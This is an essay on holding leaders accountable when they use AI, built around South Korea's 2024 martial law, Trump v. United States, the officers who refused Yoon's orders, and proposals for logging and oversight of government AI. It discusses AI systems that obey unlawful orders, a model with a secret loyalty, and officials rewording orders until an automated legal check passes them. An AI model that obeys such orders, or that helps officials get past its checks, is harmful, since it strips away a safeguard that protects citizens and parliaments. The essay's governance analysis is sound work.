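A first attempt to impeach Yoon failed before it reached a vote. The second passed on 14 December by 204 votes to 85, with 12 votes from his own party, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*. Impeachment immediately suspended him from his duties, so he couldn't lawfully command the army while the Constitutional Court considered his case. An American president, by contrast, keeps all his powers during a Senate trial.

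The court heard 16 witnesses and took 111 days. The case shows that a leader can obstruct a court by leaving its seats empty. Removal needs six votes from a court of nine, but only eight justices were sitting because the acting president had refused to fill the vacancy. International IDEA reports in *Republic of Korea* (2025) that the court found this refusal unconstitutional in February 2025. Judge Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that two more justices were due to retire on 18 April. With only six left, a single dissent would have kept Yoon in office.

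All eight justices voted to remove him on 4 April. They rejected his argument that martial law was a political decision that judges couldn't review. They also ruled that its short duration didn't excuse him, because parliament could end it only thanks to public resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police, according to the translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

### Presidential immunity in the United States

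In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court made it much harder to prosecute former presidents. The case was about Donald Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 election. The Court ruled, by six votes to three, that a former president has absolute immunity for using powers that the Constitution gives only to the president, such as granting pardons. He has at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, so prosecutors must show that a charge wouldn't interfere with the work of the presidency. He has no immunity for private acts.

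Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the country needs a president who can act boldly. He warned that a president who feared prison might avoid necessary decisions, and that each new president might prosecute the last one.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that nothing in the Constitution grants this immunity. Under the Constitution, an official removed by the Senate can still face trial, and President Ford pardoned Richard Nixon on the assumption that a former president could be prosecuted. She warned that the ruling would protect a president who organised a military coup to stay in power. Roberts accused the dissenters of using extreme hypotheticals to spread fear, but the majority didn't explain how a court should decide such a case.

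The majority also restricted the evidence that can be used against a president. Judges may not consider a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official, and prosecutors generally can't use private records of official acts to prove a different crime. If a court treated a president's instructions to a military AI system as official, a jury might never see the logs of those instructions.

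The immunity covers only the president. A general who carried out an illegal order could still go to prison unless the president pardoned him, so he has a reason to refuse. If an AI system carried out the order instead, the threat of prison might not deter anyone.

### The South Korean prosecutions

South Korea protects a sitting president from most prosecutions but not for insurrection, so prosecutors could indict President Yoon in January 2025, before his removal. ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* explains that his removal ended his immunity from other criminal investigations.

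| Charges against Yoon | Sentence | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027; prosecutors again want the death penalty |
| Bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using guards to resist arrest | Seven years | Final since July 2026 |
| Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law | 23 years, reduced from 30 | Appeals court ruled on 4 December |

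The details come from The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026), Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Yoon says he declared martial law to warn the opposition and that this was not an insurrection. His lawyers say the drones were a response to trash-carrying balloons sent by North Korea.

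The judges in the insurrection case shared one of Roberts's worries. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) reports that they refused to treat every unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection, because that might deter a president from using the army in a real emergency. They convicted Yoon because he had sent troops to stop parliament from working. The American majority addressed the same worry by barring judges from examining the president's motives. The South Korean approach seems better to me, since it protects a president who makes an honest mistake but not one who deliberately attacks parliament. But hostile prosecutors might find bad motives too easily.

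The courts haven't convicted everyone charged over martial law. Prosecutors had charged 75 people by December 2026, 56 of them with offences related to insurrection, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. In November the Supreme Court confirmed that the declaration was unlawful but said that judges must examine each defendant's intent. It sent the case of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, back to a lower court, ruling that he should have been acquitted of some charges. In October another court acquitted two former generals accused of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant (The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026)).

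It is less clear whether the fear of prosecution deters leaders. South Korean courts had already convicted four former presidents, and Yoon, a former prosecutor, had worked on one of those cases. Later presidents pardoned all four, which may have weakened the deterrent. Yoon's own conviction hasn't persuaded his supporters. Hundreds protested against it, and the leader of his party accused the new government of controlling the judges.

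### The officers who refused

The threat of punishment may have worked better on Yoon's subordinates. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, was ordered to drag lawmakers out of the Assembly. OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) reports that he said afterwards that this was clearly illegal and that anyone who did it would be held responsible later. By then he had good reason to present himself well. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him to nine years in September 2026 for his part in the operation.

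Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) attributes the officers' refusals to 40 years of holding leaders to account. That is plausible, but Amnesty is a campaign group, and the officers may also have had simpler reasons, such as not wanting to hurt anyone.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes what some of them did. Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. Military helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul, and at 22:46 he refused because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. He refused three times in all, which delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They reached the Assembly at 23:40, and lawmakers voted to lift martial law at 01:02.

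Military lawyers objected too. Colonel Yoon Bi-na and all six colleagues in her legal office opposed an order to seize the election commission's servers. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young told her corps that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a direct order from the president to help with arrests. The soldiers at the Assembly didn't fire on anyone.

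It isn't always clear who refused. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became known for telling his troops not to cross a bridge towards the Assembly, and the first special prosecutor decided not to charge him. A second team charged him in August 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the team says he sent troops to help blockade the building and didn't withdraw them immediately when he was ordered to remove lawmakers. Cho says he thought the deployment was a drill and that he deliberately held his troops back.

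Soldiers also can't refuse an unlawful mission if they don't know what it is. According to an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, commanders hadn't told the special forces at the Assembly the real purpose of their mission.

Prosecutors have also charged people for doing too little to stop martial law. They accuse Kim Myung-soo, then the country's highest-ranking officer, of failing to act even though his aides warned him several times that troops should leave the Assembly. He says the defence minister had sidelined him (The Korea Times' *Special counsel indicts ex-JCS chief over martial law involvement* (2026)).

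### What an automated army would lose

If software had controlled the airspace over Seoul and approved any flight with a valid military code, the helicopters might have landed at about 23:00, two hours before the vote. Some lawmakers had to climb walls to get in, and soldiers who arrived earlier could have kept more lawmakers out. We can't know whether the vote would have failed, but parliament would have had less time to gather.

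A long chain of command gives people more chances to object. As an illustration, suppose an order passes through 20 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing or stalling. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If AI systems that obey every order replace 15 of these people, the chance falls to about 23%. Real decisions aren't independent, since one officer's refusal may encourage the next. A single refusal also may not stop an operation. But the calculation shows how much automating most of a chain could weaken this check, even if a few people remained in it.

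Automation would also reduce the number of witnesses. Much of the evidence against Yoon came from ministers and officers who had heard him give orders. Logs could replace some of their testimony and might be more accurate, but a leader who controlled the logs could delete them more easily than silence hundreds of soldiers.

On the other hand, human refusal is partly a matter of luck. Another officer in Kim Moon-sang's place might have approved the flight at 22:46. Copies of the same AI system are likely to respond in the same way, so a system that reliably refused unlawful orders could be safer than a divided army, but one that reliably obeyed them would be much more dangerous.

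### Proposed rules for government AI

Forethought first proposes legal limits on autonomous weapons. In the United States, only a Department of Defense directive specifically governs these weapons, and the department can withdraw it at any time. A law could limit how much autonomous force one person commands, or require several people to approve its use. It could also require technical limits on where the weapons can operate, which would make it harder to use them against domestic opponents.

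Forethought also wants agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. Other AI systems could search these logs and report suspicious behaviour to a committee of Congress or a court that already handles secrets. Many government contracts now forbid the supplier from keeping any data, so it can't see how an agency uses its model. As with company logs, an independent body should get its own copy, and for agency logs that body should be outside the executive branch.

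Someone has to be cleared to read these records. Since 2021, each US senator has been allowed one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence. Extending this to the House would help its members ask better questions, especially if some aides understood AI. The executive branch would still decide who received a clearance, so a law might need to set a deadline for each decision and allow an appeal.

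Buying AI from several suppliers would reduce the damage that a secret loyalty in one company's model could do, because officials could use a rival's model to check its work. But a government with several suppliers can also more easily drop one that refuses to help with something illegal.

For ordinary government decisions, Caputo proposes that each agency keep a file on every AI system it uses, recording the system's purpose, tests and versions. A major update would count as a change to the rules the system applies, so the agency would have to follow the legal procedure for changing rules. Judges would defer to an agency only if it had audited its AI to a set standard. These measures could help people who sue after losing a benefit, but they would do much less to check a secret military order.

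The most ambitious idea is to train government AI to follow the law even when an official tells it not to. A more modest idea is to train it to refuse only requests to help overthrow the constitutional order.

### Objections about secrecy, speed and lawfulness

Detailed logs of military AI would be very useful to a foreign spy, which is a good reason to store them securely and restrict who can read them. Officials could object to keeping such logs at all, but the risk of spying doesn't justify having no records. Oversight bodies already handle other secrets of this kind.

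Speed is a more serious problem. A missile defence system may have only seconds to respond, and Forethought accepts that safeguards are of little use if a democracy loses to a foreign enemy. The strictest rules could therefore apply to domestic uses, such as monitoring citizens or moving troops into a capital city, where a ten-minute delay would usually do little harm. A leader might try to avoid these rules by calling a domestic protest a foreign attack, as Yoon did when he claimed to be fighting "anti-state forces".

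It is also hard to say who should decide what is lawful. South Korea's Supreme Court took almost two years to give its first ruling on whether the martial law declaration was legal, but an AI system would have to decide within minutes. If it relied on the government's lawyers, they could approve almost anything. In 2002, for example, lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote that harsh interrogation methods were legal. If it relied on the company that built it, the company's engineers would have a veto over an elected government.

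South Korea hasn't settled when even human soldiers may refuse an unlawful order. A bill from the ruling bloc would let them refuse a "clearly unlawful" order without harming their careers (Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*). The defence ministry has since considered a slower procedure in which soldiers object first and someone assesses the order before they can refuse it (The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*). Opponents, including a lawmaker cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine*, fear that either version would weaken the chain of command.

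A narrow rule is easier to apply than a general duty to obey the law. In July 2025 South Korea barred soldiers and police from entering the National Assembly without the Speaker's permission, as The Star's *South Korea's parliament passes revision to rules governing martial law* (2025) reports. A military AI system could follow this rule without interpreting the constitution, just by checking for the Speaker's approval using a key that the president couldn't copy.

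Precise rules create another risk. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model of a government that automates checks on its own decisions and then loses power to someone with worse intentions. Some actions are clearly legal and some clearly illegal, but many fall in between. The system passes or flags each action. Officials can keep rewriting a questionable order until it passes, so they gradually learn what the system will allow. Once obvious violations are no longer worthwhile, making the checks more standardised can make abuse easier.

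For example, suppose each new wording of an order has an independent 10% chance of passing. An official who tries 20 versions has a

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

chance of getting one through. Peterson doesn't conclude that governments should abandon such checks. They could limit the number of attempts, and send rejected versions to an outside reviewer, who would see what the official had really been trying to do.

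### The government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI that set up a voluntary programme for testing frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, argues that the programme was really a licensing system. The administration soon revoked public access to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, because of security fears. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The essay carries a disclaimer that it doesn't give OpenAI's view, which suggests that the writer has a connection to OpenAI, a company with a direct interest in the policy.

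He thinks the security concerns were legitimate. His main complaint is that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Part of the testing programme was classified. Senior officials had dismissed the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days of his appointment, and had reportedly ordered the centre's staff to stop work for much of the crisis.

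The officials answered to their superiors and ultimately to the president, who had signed the order. Congress could question them, but it had no published standard to judge their decisions against. A company can challenge a formal ban in court, but an informal request gives a judge less to review. A company may also prefer not to sue the officials who will decide on its next approval. By Bovens's definition of accountability, some forums could have asked the officials for an explanation, but little would have made them give a useful one.

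Restricting a dangerous model may have been right, but a government that keeps a model from the public may still use it. According to Forethought, the order gives parts of the US government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This resembles the private-access case, except that officials have the access instead of the eight friends. The same public standard should apply to officials' own use, and a congressional committee should see who has early access and how they use it.

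A similar problem arose when the Department of Defense labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some uses of its models. A label meant for security threats is a poor way to settle a disagreement about a contract, even though the department's defenders could argue that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Just Security reports that some commentators saw political retaliation and a possible breach of constitutional rights.

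The officials responsible answered to the secretary of defense and the president, who were on the same side of the dispute. Congress could have required them to show evidence of a security risk, and a court could review the label because it was a formal decision. A law could strengthen this check by requiring written reasons and a review by someone outside the department before such a label takes effect.

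The same government can approve an AI company's models, buy them and exclude the company from contracts. These powers give officials a lot of influence over the company's head, who may one day need to refuse an illegal request from them.

### A one-party state

China's Communist Party has powerful bodies for investigating officials. Its anti-corruption commission can detain suspects for months without a lawyer, and in 2024 the party expelled two former defence ministers. A Chinese official who used a military AI system for private gain would risk detention and expulsion from the party.

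But the investigators answer to the party leadership, which Xi Jinping heads. He also leads the commissions that control the armed forces and oversee government audits, so an audit of his own use of AI would need his consent. The legislature can legally remove the president, but it has never rejected a government bill, and in 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms.

Twelve members of Yoon's own party voted to impeach him and kept their seats in parliament. A Chinese legislator who tried something similar could expect the Communist Party to investigate him. The realistic check on a leader like Xi is a revolt by his colleagues. Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev this way in 1964, with help from the head of the security service. If AI systems ran the security service and took orders only from the leader, his colleagues could not persuade anyone there to help them.
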